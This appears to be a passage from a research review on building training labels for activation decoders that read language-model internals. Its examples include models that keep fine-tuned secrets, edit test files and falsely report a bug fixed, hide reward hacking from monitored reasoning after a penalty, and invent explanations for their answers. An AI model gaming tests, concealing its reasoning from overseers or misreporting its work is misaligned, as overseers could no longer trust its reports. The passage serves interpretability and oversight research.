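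Choi and colleagues also tested their decoders on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The 8B decoder matched the user's actual gender in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked the target model directly. It matched the gender implied by the model's behaviour in 73 per cent of cases, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders. One would hope for this pattern from a decoder that reads the model's conclusions about the user rather than the facts.

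The decoder outperformed asking the model directly mainly on gender. On other attributes, direct questions often did well, particularly in multiple-choice form. With the 70B model on PRISM, the decoder identified gender in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for free-form questions and 6 per cent for multiple-choice questions. The decoder's score is still poor for a question with two common answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but much of the gap could also come from the larger model declining to discuss a sensitive attribute.

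Revealed beliefs are difficult to measure outside synthetic data because the question used to measure a belief can create it. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found two requests that worked for gender in the 8B model, a Wikipedia-style infobox and an obituary. They found none that was free of heavy bias for the 70B model, or for any other attribute in either model. They therefore describe SynthSys as noisily labelled.

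The filter also removes examples in which the model's replies don't show the belief. If a model has registered that the user is a woman but consistently hides it, that example is dropped. The labels still come from the system prompt, but the training data loses the cases that would teach a decoder to detect beliefs the model's behavior doesn't reveal.

### Roles in which everything agrees

Labels from system prompts and assigned personas don't depend on what the target model says about itself, but the model is unlikely to contradict them. If the prompt tells it to be a pirate, it talks like a pirate, and in the scripted dialogues it agrees to be one. Because these labels match both the model's behaviour and its self-description, they don't favour a decoder that reads the model's state over one that predicts how the model would present itself.

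An experimenter could separate a model's goal from its self-presentation by using different controls. For example, a system prompt might order the model to steer every conversation towards buying a boat and to deny having that aim. The label "to sell boats" would then contradict the model's description of itself and, if the model steered subtly enough, the apparent content of its replies. A dataset with many such prompts would penalise a decoder that relied on self-presentation. The LatentQA procedure does not seek out these cases, although some may have arisen by chance among its several thousand goals.

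### Goals that no prompt assigned

Safety researchers worry most about goals that nobody wrote down, which a model might pick up in training and pursue under any prompt. An assigned goal enters the activations from a particular place in the context, but a goal learned in training is stored in the weights, and there may be no passage the model could attend to for it. There is therefore no clear reason to expect a decoder that has learned to find traces of an instruction to recognise a goal that comes from the weights.

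Training on thousands of assigned goals may also teach a decoder to treat "What is the model's goal?" as a question about what the prompt told the model to do. For a model with no special instructions, the decoder might answer "to be helpful", which would describe the prompt correctly even if the model had some other aim.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* distinguishes two hypotheses about a chat model given a persona in its system prompt. Under the first, the model merely predicts what the persona would say and probably doesn't hold the persona's values itself. Under the second, the persona's values are the model's own. To tell these apart, the experimenters tell the model that its persona has false beliefs, for instance that chlorine gas is harmless. If the model shares its persona's concern for people's safety, it should warn about the gas under every system prompt.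 If it is only predicting a character, it should tend to repeat the false belief. The LatentQA labels use the same words under both hypotheses. The label "To sail the Seven Seas" fits the pirate in either case, but it describes something the model wants only under the second.

Some evidence suggests that training on assigned roles transfers to secrets in a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders on the LatentQA data alone and applied them to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. On all three kinds of secret, the decoders came within the standard error of the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The most impressive result was on models that deny knowing the user's gender, where the best decoder named the gender correctly 91 per cent of the time even though no prompt stated it.

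The other two results are weaker evidence. One kind of model received its secret as a coded instruction in the prompt, which is similar to being assigned a role. Another had a secret word in its weights, but the best earlier method found that word only 4 per cent of the time, so equalling it shows little. The researchers also recorded activations on prompts that tried to draw the secret out, and a model may represent a secret more strongly when someone is asking for it than during ordinary work.

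The 91 per cent score depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the decoder's weights. With the second-best rate, the score fell to 65 per cent. Experimenters who know the secret can score the decoders and pick the better one, but an auditor looking for a goal that may not exist could end up with two decoders that disagree and no way to choose between them. Adding classification and text-prediction tasks to the training data gave more consistent results, although Karvonen and colleagues report that the resulting oracles still often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

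This supports using role-trained decoders to generate leads about unassigned goals. An investigator can check the model's behaviour for any specific, unexpected goal that a decoder reports. The investigator learns very little if the decoder reports no such goal, because every goal in its training examples came from an instruction.

### Questions the activations may not answer

*Building Better Activation Oracles* criticises the LatentQA questions, which often ask about one specific detail of a complicated prompt given to the target model. The paper argues that the activations often don't contain that detail in a form the decoder can easily retrieve. Such a question at best trains the decoder to reconstruct the prompt's text from the activations (text inversion), and at worst rewards guessing.

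Minimising the loss can teach the decoder to guess details that the activations don't contain. Suppose the control describes a pirate with a grudge, and the question asks whom the pirate resents. The grudge is of little use to the target in working out the colour of the sky, so the activations over the stimulus may not include it. If the answer is "the navy" in 70 per cent of such dialogues, the decoder gets its lowest average loss, about 0.61, by giving "the navy" a probability of 0.7 whatever the activations contain. Pan and colleagues have the decoder output its most probable token at each step, so it will answer "the navy" every time, without any sign that the answer is a guess. An answer such as "the activations don't show this" matches none of these labels, so training pushes its probability towards zero.

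A decoder trained this way would produce the confident confabulations that users of activation oracles complain about. To test the effect of the dataset, *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaced LatentQA with questions built from the target model's own reasoning and left the rest of the training recipe unchanged. The average score on a broad benchmark, adjusted so that chance counts as zero, rose from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any change the researchers tried.

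The experiment shows that the new data are better, but it can't isolate guessing as the reason because the replacement also introduced on-policy text (text the target wrote itself) and a newer labeller. Measured hallucination rose at first, which the researchers attribute to the new decoder making more specific claims that a judge could catch. The original data also did well when Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on LatentQA and tested it on beliefs about users. The decoder did about as well on PRISM as decoders trained for that purpose, a little worse on SynthSys, and almost perfectly on a set of first-person descriptions. In those descriptions, the text at the recorded positions contained the clue, so a decoder could answer "South Korea" by recovering a sentence about a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew.

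## Labels from the surrounding text

Anyone can check a label about the passage that the target model was reading. A reader can look at the passage to see whether it mentions London, or whether the next words were "because of the wind". The reader doesn't have to guess whether the model took up an instruction, as with "To sail the Seven Seas". Researchers can also easily make almost any number of these labels from web pages, and they make up most of the training data for activation oracles.

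Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about one million examples:

| Task | Examples | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby words | 600,000 | The passage itself |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 336,000 | Existing collections of labelled text |
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | The LatentQA dataset |

The activations come in equal parts from three layers, which are 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the target model. Training an oracle for an 8B model took about ten hours on a single data-centre GPU.

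### Yes-or-no questions about a passage

The yes-or-no questions draw on seven published collections, with 48,000 examples from each. They cover properties such as the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a film review and the tense of a verb. In one example, the target model reads "contains no wit, only labored gags", and the decoder receives an activation from near the end of the passage with the question "Is this a negative review?" The answer is yes. Some collections record only the correct category of each text, so half of the questions are given a wrong category. "They played soccer yesterday" might be paired with the question "Is this statement in the present tense?" and the answer no.

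Two-thirds of these examples give the decoder a single activation, because a decoder that receives activations from the whole passage can solve many of the tasks by text inversion. The researchers also varied the activation's position among the last few tokens, because they found that a fixed position made the decoders brittle.

Like the label "Irish" taken from a user's passport, these labels can be correct without describing the target model. The model may be wrong about an obscure statement, and it may not represent the tone of a review that is labeled negative. If a decoder classifies new reviews from activations alone more accurately than it could by guessing from the question, the activations must contain enough information to work out the tone. But they may encode only the words of the review, leaving the decoder to infer the tone from them.

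A decoder's probabilities can also contain a signal that its yes-or-no answers don't show. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "no" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead ranked the replies by how strongly the oracle's probabilities favoured "yes", a sycophantic reply ranked above an ordinary one in 83 per cent of pairs.

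### Predicting the neighbouring words

The larger task needs no annotators. The researchers run the target model on a passage, store the activations over a few consecutive tokens, and ask the decoder for the words just before or just after them. Half the passages come from web pages and half from real conversations with chatbots. The number of activations and the number of words to predict both vary at random, from 1 to 20 in the paper's main description and up to 50 in its appendix. The words to predict never overlap with the tokens that produced the activations, so the decoder can't succeed by copying those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compare the task to pre-training, in which a language model learns by predicting raw text.

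Suppose the passage is "The ferry was late because of the wind" and the decoder receives the activation at "late". If the question asks for the previous words, the label is "The ferry was". Text inversion is the intended task here, because the decoder has to recover words that attention carried forward from earlier positions.

If the decoder is asked for the next words, the label is the web page's actual continuation, "because of the wind", even though the target model may have predicted "again". The target's prediction is still useful to the decoder, since language models often predict the next word correctly. But the decoder is a language model too, so it can recover "The ferry was late" from the activations and predict the next words itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* objects to web text because predicting its continuation requires knowledge of the earlier text, but not necessarily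 of what the target model was computing. The paper instead uses text that the target generated.

The same paper warns against judging this kind of training by its loss. Text-prediction loss falls very reliably as training data grows, but the decoder may only be learning surface statistics of text, without getting better at answering the questions an investigator would ask.

Web text is still a large part of newer training recipes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B whose training was 37.5 per cent predicting web text, 37.5 per cent modelling users, and 25 per cent predicting the model's replies and reasoning.

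### What text prediction adds to the mixture

Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with decoders trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus the yes-or-no questions, and on the full mixture. The decoder trained on the full mixture scored best in ten of the twelve combinations of target model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

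Each step in that comparison adds both more examples and a new kind of example. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained two decoders for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on system-prompt and yes-or-no examples. For the other, 60 per cent of the examples were text prediction, and the remaining 160,000 had a question and answer of the usual kind. The decoder with text prediction did better on most measures. A decoder trained on the full million examples did best overall.

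At this scale, text prediction helped more than additional yes-or-no questions, at least for one 8B model. The experiment doesn't show why. Text prediction might teach a decoder to read more of what an activation contains, or it might just give the decoder practice in taking vectors as input.

### Questions that a language model writes about the passage

Training can also use open-ended questions about a passage, which are closer to what an investigator would ask. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains decoders to read the activations of other models, including models from different families. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the training questions and answers from passages of at most 64 tokens, taken from sources such as Wikipedia, news reports, scientific abstracts, tweets and users' requests to chatbots. For instance, it wrote the question "What country is this place located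 in?" and the answer "France" for "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France". For factual questions, Qwen3-14B had instructions not to name the subject or quote four or more consecutive words of the passage, so that the question wouldn't reveal the answer.

The researchers trained decoders on 200,000, 422,000, 750,000 and 951,000 of these pairs. Performance generally improved with more data, and the full set gave the best results on both word overlap with the reference answers and similarity of meaning. Before this stage, they had trained one part of the system, which converts activations into decoder input, on reconstructing passages. Skipping that earlier training made the later answers worse, especially with the full set of questions. This somewhat supports the idea that text tasks help by teaching a decoder to take in vectors.

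Even with 951,000 pairs, the decoder's answers were much less reliable than its labels. Two language models graded samples of 50 answers against the source passages. On factual questions, 64 to 70 per cent of answers were at least roughly on topic, but only 24 to 30 per cent had details that the passage at least partly supported. At most 16 per cent of the decoder's summaries were at least roughly on topic. One passage reported that Syria had moved some of its security forces within Lebanon, but the decoder's answer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees.

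The researchers also ran the trained decoder without any activations. It still did substantially better than an untrained model on classification-style questions, because it had learned what answers to such questions tend to look like. On facts and summaries, it did far worse than it had with activations, so those answers depended on the activations. A good score on classification questions is therefore weak evidence that a decoder uses the activations, unless the same decoder does worse without them.

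### A model that sees only the text

Removing the activations tests whether a decoder uses them at all. Replacing them with the passage is a harder test. If a model that reads the passage answers the questions just as well, the questions can't show that the decoder found anything in the activations beyond what can be learned from the passage.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* applied this comparison to fact extraction, the attribute task on which trained decoders had seemed strong. The target model reads a text fragment that mentions something, such as paella, and the question is about a related fact, such as its country of origin. The decoder had been trained on LatentQA and received activations from the whole fragment. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that received the fragment and the question as text. An answer counted as correct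 if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

| Fact to extract | Llama 3, decoder | Llama 3, text only | Ministral, decoder | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Dish's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
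| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The averages are equal for Llama 3, and the text-only model is ahead for Ministral, mostly because of the constellation task. These averages give each task the same weight, although the dish task has 36 examples and the position task has 1,344. If every example counts equally, the decoder scores about 0.71 to the text-only model's 0.66 on Llama 3, and about 0.66 to its 0.69 on Ministral. The decoder's lead on Llama 3 may not come from privileged information at all, because the text-only model tended to give long answers that could run past the 20-token limit, while LatentQA had trained the decoder to be brief.

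The decoder did not receive the fragment, so it must have extracted something from the activations. It may have extracted only the word "paella" and supplied "Spain" from its own stored knowledge, as with Italy and the euro.

One good objection to comparisons of this kind is that the text-only model is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the same text and may be using the same information that the decoder reads. *Building Better Activation Oracles* raises this point about its own control, a model trained on the oracle's objective with the full preceding text in place of activations. The control and the oracle performed similarly in one early run, but the researchers are not confident enough in the result to present it as strong evidence. They add that even if the two matched completely, oracles would still be useful for finding out whether a particular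 activation contains something, or for auditing a different model. A complete match would remove the case for using oracles to monitor a model, since a monitor could read the text instead.

The objection loses its force when the target model has learned something the copy has not. A copy of the original model can't find a fine-tuned secret by reading a prompt that doesn't mention it, so if a decoder beats the text-only model on such a question, that is stronger evidence that it uses the activations.

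### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A decoder has no access to the passage, so text inversion is only possible if the activations preserve it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested this in two steps:

1. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3 to reproduce a passage from its layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. They then applied it to the fact-extraction fragments, which it had not seen in training.
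2. They gave the rebuilt fragment and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, which had no access to the activations.

With activations from every token, the rebuilt text was almost perfect, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Using the rebuilt text, the ordinary model averaged 0.64 on the questions, matching both its score with the original text and the trained decoder's score. The equivalent experiment with Ministral gave 0.68 for both the rebuilt and the original text.

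With only the last token's activation, BLEU fell to about 6, or 13 with a different kind of inversion model. The rebuilt texts kept the original's structure but lost specific details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on these texts were correct at most about 30 per cent of the time.

The experiment shows that the activations contain the text and that the text is enough to produce the decoder's score, but it doesn't show that the trained decoder works this way. That decoder had also been trained on LatentQA, which contains no text-prediction task. An oracle whose training is 60 per cent recovering or continuing text has had far more practice at text inversion than that decoder.

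*Faithful Activation Verbalization* gives reason to doubt that limiting a decoder to a single vector prevents text inversion, despite the low scores with one activation. Its decoder rebuilds a passage of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt passage. After ordinary training on reconstruction, this method scored 0.46 on Llama activations, slightly below the best decoders trained on questions. The researchers then generated several versions of each passage and trained the decoder to prefer those that supported correct answers and kept names and numbers, which raised the score to 0.61. An activation oracle trained on the same data scored 0.42, a LatentQA decoder 0.48 and the Universal Activation Verbalizer 0.49.

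The gap may overstate the new method's advantage, because the model that graded the final answers also supplied the training signal. But a procedure that can answer only from reconstructed text got the top score on a test for activation decoders, using one activation per passage. High scores on questions about a passage therefore don't show that a decoder does more than reconstruct the text and answer from it.

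Rebuilding the text openly also reduced one kind of confabulation. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the three decoders trained on questions invented a name for the patient in 87 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the two-step method. None of the methods gave the right name more than 9 per cent of the time, so the main difference was that the two-step method usually left the name out. However, after the preference training, the two-step method's accuracy on the patient's sex fell to 70 per cent, the same as for a model with no information about the patient.

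### When the text is the model's own speech

Labels from the surrounding text don't depend on what the target model says about itself, because a web author or an annotator supplied them. The chatbot conversations used in training probably include some chatbots' descriptions of themselves, but that collection predates the target models, and the decoder learns to predict these descriptions as text, not as answers about its target. The labels also can't contradict the target's self-report, because they don't describe the target.

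Circularity can return when someone uses the decoder. Suppose a model with a hidden goal writes "My only aim is to help you". An investigator records the activations over that sentence and asks the decoder what the model's aim is. A decoder trained extensively to recover text can reconstruct the sentence and answer "to help the user". The answer then repeats the model's self-report, even though the decoder's training labels included no self-reports.

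*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that text inversion could explain many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles. The paper attributes this to the training mixture, in which most examples involve predicting tokens near an activation, so an oracle can answer by paraphrasing the nearby text.

Supplying fewer activations makes it harder for an oracle to recover the transcript, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that hallucinations decrease roughly in proportion to the number of activations an oracle receives. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reads activations from up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript before it answers a question about the model's conduct. These activations give it more evidence about the model's state, but also nearly everything it would need to reconstruct what the model wrote.

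An investigator can instead record activations before the model has made any statement about itself, for example over the user's opening message. The text then contains no denial for the decoder to recover, though the decoder could still detect one that the model is preparing to make.

### Whether the skill carries over

The best defence of text labels is that they teach a decoder a skill that also applies to information from other sources. A target model may represent "tree" in a similar way whether the word has just appeared in its input or the concept is active for some other reason. A decoder that has learned to recognise that representation from millions of ordinary passages could then name it in both cases.

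Karvonen and colleagues found evidence for this kind of transfer. Their oracles recovered secrets and biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into target models, although no prompt contained this information and all the oracles' training activations came from models without that fine-tuning. Adding text prediction to the training mixture produced large gains on these tests for Qwen3-8B, but the choice of mixture made no clear difference to how well an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered the biographical facts.

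An oracle has also beaten a text-only model on a question about reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested whether an oracle could explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of thought. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, more than Qwen3-8B scored when given the full text and the same question. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26. The oracle's advantage is some evidence that it used more than the text, but it had also been trained to answer questions about text and activations, and the ordinary Qwen3-8B had not.

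Text labels can also train a decoder to ignore what an investigator is looking for. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, oracles trained on a secret-keeping model's activations often missed its secret word, while an oracle trained on the original model's activations, with the same training data, was more successful. This may be because the secret leaves a trace in the secret-keeping model's activations whatever text it processes. If the word is "moon" and the passage is a recipe, a decoder that mentions the moon fails to match the label. Over many passages, training would teach the decoder to treat the trace as noise. An oracle trained on the original model would not learn to do this, because the trace is absent from that model's activations.

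If that explanation is right, a developer who uses text labels should take the training activations from a version of the model without the suspected secret. A developer can do this when the secret came from a known round of fine-tuning, but there may be no such version if the secret is a goal that developed gradually over the model's main training.

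## Labels from the model's own outputs

The labels described so far mostly record what someone told the target model or what it read. Investigators more often want to know what the model is about to do and why. The obvious source of labels for that is what the model outputs next.

A model's outputs differ a great deal in what they can establish. Suppose a coding model has to repair a program that fails its tests. It writes some reasoning, changes the test file so that the tests pass, and then tells the user that it has fixed the bug. A developer who needs a label for the activations just before the edit has several candidates:

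| Output | Label | What the label establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "It will change the test file" | What the model did, which anyone can check in the file |
| Written reasoning | "It thinks the tests are too strict" | What the model wrote before it acted |
| Self-report | "It is fixing the bug" | What the model told the user |

Of the two labels that concern what the model did, the one from behaviour contradicts what it told the user.

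A self-report is also a behaviour, so labels about the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model makes the tests pass without fixing the bug, then tells the user that it fixed the bug. The label "it fixed the bug" is correct for the question "What will the model tell the user?" but false for "How did the model make the tests pass?" A developer who collects outputs in bulk therefore has to check whether each question is about what the model said or whether its label relies on what the model said being true.

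Written reasoning falls between behaviour and self-report. Nobody asked the model to describe itself, and the model uses the reasoning as input for its answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But it can leave out what drove the answer or give a false reason for it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations failed to describe the factors behind their decisions.

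### Questions about reasoning that comes later

*Building Better Activation Oracles* has the most developed method for turning written reasoning into labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the target model's reasoning into a prefix and a suffix and writes a question about the suffix. The decoder receives activations from the prefix and has to give the answer found in the suffix.

For example, the target might be adding up the cost of a trip, with a prefix that ends "so the total is 84. Hmm". In the suffix, the target writes that it counted the return ticket twice. "Will the model check its work?" would be a poor question because readers can answer it from the "Hmm". "What mistake is the model about to find?" is better if the mistake isn't obvious from the prefix.

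The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* names two principles behind this design. Solvability means the activations should contain the answer. Targetedness means the decoder shouldn't be able to succeed by text inversion.

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet, and Sonnet has to judge both from text alone. A developer can test for text inversion by giving the prefix to a model without activations and discarding the questions it answers correctly. Solvability has no comparable test until a good decoder exists, because when a decoder fails on a question, the information may be missing from the activations or the decoder may be bad at finding it. The researchers warn that language models are not very good at writing questions for activation oracles or at telling good ones from bad.

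A question may be hard for Sonnet but easy for the decoder. As with web text, the decoder can recover the prefix and continue it by itself. This shortcut works better on the target's own text because the decoder starts as a copy of the target.

Solvability is also limited by chance, because a language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so some of the suffix is undecided when the prefix ends. If the target would recheck its sum in six out of ten continuations, a label taken from a single continuation records one random outcome, and even the best possible decoder could only give "yes" a probability of 0.6.

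### How much the new questions helped

The new questions were one of four changes to the training. The researchers also took the text-prediction passages from the target's reasoning instead of the web, had the decoder read five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength at which activations enter the decoder. The four changes together raised the average score on AObench, a benchmark they built, from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions account for about a third of the rise.

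The researchers call the improvement in capability marginal, but they are more positive about the reduction in vagueness. The decoder's score for giving concrete answers specific to the problem rose from 0.076 to 0.205, with chance again counted as zero. That is a large relative gain from a very low start, and most of it came from the new questions and the additional layers.

They also have doubts about their own comparisons. Replacing web passages with the target's reasoning gained only about 0.03 alone. In the full recipe, its effect is hard to separate from that of the questions, which come from the same kind of text. The language models that judged open-ended answers were noisy, and the wording of a question could shift several scores, although the ranking of the recipes stayed the same across repeated runs. The paper attributes a gain of about 0.05 to additional layers, but the conference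 abstract says that they lowered the training loss without substantially improving results.

The reasoning used for training was also disproportionately about mathematics. When a model works out a sum, the written steps are most of the work, and it has little reason to hide one. Labels from such text are probably about as trustworthy as labels from reasoning can be, but they give a decoder almost no examples of a model with an unstated motive.

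### When the reasoning leaves something out

The labels become circular again in those cases, because they depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. If the coding model never writes that it is changing the tests to get a better score, no labeller can include that reason in an answer. If it falsely writes that it is changing them because the specification is out of date, that reason becomes the label and the decoder learns to give it.

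Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives some idea of how large this gap can become. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

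- Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This suggests the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

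Consider a decoder whose labels come from a labeller that reads these traces and answers the question "Is the model taking a shortcut?" Suppose the model takes 1,000 shortcuts in some number of tasks at the start of training, and that the 26 per cent increase applies to the number of shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
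| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The labels would show shortcuts falling by about 10 per cent, when they actually rose by 26 per cent. By the end, 459 of the 1,260 shortcuts are labelled "no". The 61 per cent fall is larger because it counts words, and a model can mention the same shortcut once or many times.

These wrong labels follow a pattern that a decoder can learn. If a decoder recognises every shortcut and gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99, its average loss on the shortcuts from the end of training is about 1.7. A decoder that is equally confident but recognises only the shortcuts the model is going to mention has a loss of 0.01. With traces from the start of training, the first decoder's loss would have been about 0.5. So the more shortcuts the model leaves unmentioned, the more strongly the decoder is trained to detect whether the model will mention a shortcut. A test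 set made in the same way would give the second decoder a nearly perfect score.

This assumes that the activations differ between shortcuts the model will mention and shortcuts it won't. If they don't, the decoder can't learn to separate the two and will give "yes" a probability of about 0.64 whenever it detects a shortcut. An investigator who saw only yes-or-no answers would still get "yes" every time, which is much better.

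Failures with prefix-suffix questions would probably be harder to notice. Sonnet asks about what the suffix contains, so if the model takes a shortcut that the suffix doesn't mention, Sonnet would usually ask about something else, such as which loop the model is about to rewrite. The label would be correct, but it wouldn't train the decoder to name silent shortcuts.

A developer could avoid much of this by taking the label from the solution. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers is a hack regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. The developer could also train the decoder on traces from before the penalty took effect, when the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, and then apply it to the later model. That would work only if the later model still represents shortcuts in roughly the same way, and Google's figures don't show whether it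 does.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang and colleagues introduced Predictive Concept Decoders, which they set out to train on a model's behaviour. They argue that predicting this behaviour from the model's activations gives a natural training signal, because anyone can compare the prediction with what the model does.

Their encoder turns each activation a into the list of concepts that the decoder reads:

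a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here W_enc scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions, one for each concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into an input vector for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts useful for many questions. An investigator can also look at the 16 concepts the decoder was given when it produced a surprising answer.

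The labels are less closely tied to the target's behaviour than the aim suggests. In the first stage of training, the target reads 32 tokens of a web page, the encoder receives the activations over the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens of the page's actual text. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target's own predictions, which do reflect its behaviour, and got similar but slightly worse results. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about users, using the filtered SynthSys labels, which come from system prompts.

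The finished decoder did give answers that the target model wouldn't. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers that it couldn't produce unaided, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". The model then answered correctly, but when they asked how, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. Decoders that read the activations over the user's message revealed the hint far more often than the model did. If the researchers had used the model's replies as labels, they would have trained the decoder to repeat the made-up explanations.

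Text inversion could also explain this result, because the hint was in the message whose activations the decoder received. One response from a LatentQA-style decoder in the same test was that the question had revealed the answer.

In a second case, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and typically gave the user's safety as its reason. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half the cases. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts.

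Huang and colleagues regard this match as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in the model, because a separate procedure wrote the concept descriptions. The match seems to be weak evidence that the model refuses because of liability. The decoder answers from those same concepts, so we should expect some agreement. The description also covers full stops and references to future events, and the question suggested self-interest. They acknowledge that it is hard to directly test why a refusal occurred. If liability plays a part, a labeller working from the refusals would have missed it and written "to protect the user" all 50 times.

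The decoder's account of an arithmetic error has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked about non-numerical concepts, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. That evidence comes from changing the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on the decoder or the model's own explanations.

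### Labels from repeated samples

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* takes its labels from behaviour more directly. It gives the target model a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer runs on the target's own weights and has the conversation in its context, so it isn't an activation decoder. But its training data could also be used to train a decoder, and the researchers compare the observer with one.

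To reduce the effect of chance, five replies are sampled for each user prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 writes questions and answers that fit the whole set. These questions and answers make up half the data for the first stage of training. The other half consists of questions about traits that a hidden system prompt gave the assistant, such as talking like a pirate.

A second stage uses harder questions. Some are multiple-choice questions about the reply the assistant will give, with wrong options taken from four other models' replies to the same prompt. A general idea of how chatbots talk is not enough to pick the right one. Others ask how the assistant would behave if someone edited the prompt. The researchers make the edit, sample replies, and measure the frequency f with which the behaviour appears. If the observer states a probability p, its penalty is

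(p − f)²

Suppose the assistant gives in to the user in 70 per cent of samples. An observer that answers 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.01, and one that answers 1 receives a penalty of 0.09. This penalty therefore favours observers that express uncertainty when the behaviour is uncertain, unlike the LatentQA questions that rewarded a confident guess.

The researchers tested the observer on held-out tasks such as detecting sycophancy, lies and false claims to have run code. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks an example of the behaviour above an example without it, so guessing scores 0.5:

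| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant answering about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| A stronger outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

These figures are for answers without reasoning. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model that did the same. The gap between the activation oracle and asking the assistant is small, and both score lower than the outside model that reads the transcript. Some of the tests also have few examples, with only 40 of reward hacking.

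To test whether access to the target's internals helped, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the observer's data. These models scored 0.684 and 0.647, well below the observer, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But both models also did worse than the outside model that had no such training, so they may have been poor monitors to begin with, or the training may have harmed them. This makes it hard to estimate the size of the advantage from access.

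### Training a model to describe itself

The observer is one of several recent attempts to train a model to talk about its own behaviour. Others train the assistant to confess to misbehaviour, or to be more honest in general. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* argues that an honest model can still be wrong about itself, and that neither method rewards accurate self-knowledge on open-ended questions. Training on labels checked against the model's behaviour does reward this accuracy, at least for the behaviour the labels cover.

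In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations that never relied on what the model said about its reasons. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers then removed the hint and ran the model again. If the answer changed from A to B, the correct explanation was that the answer would change to B without the hint, and if it stayed the same, that the hint made no difference. Because the label came from comparing the two answers, it could contradict the model's claim that it didn't follow hints.

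Training on explanations may change the behaviour they describe, which would leave the labels out of date. Guo and colleagues therefore minimised

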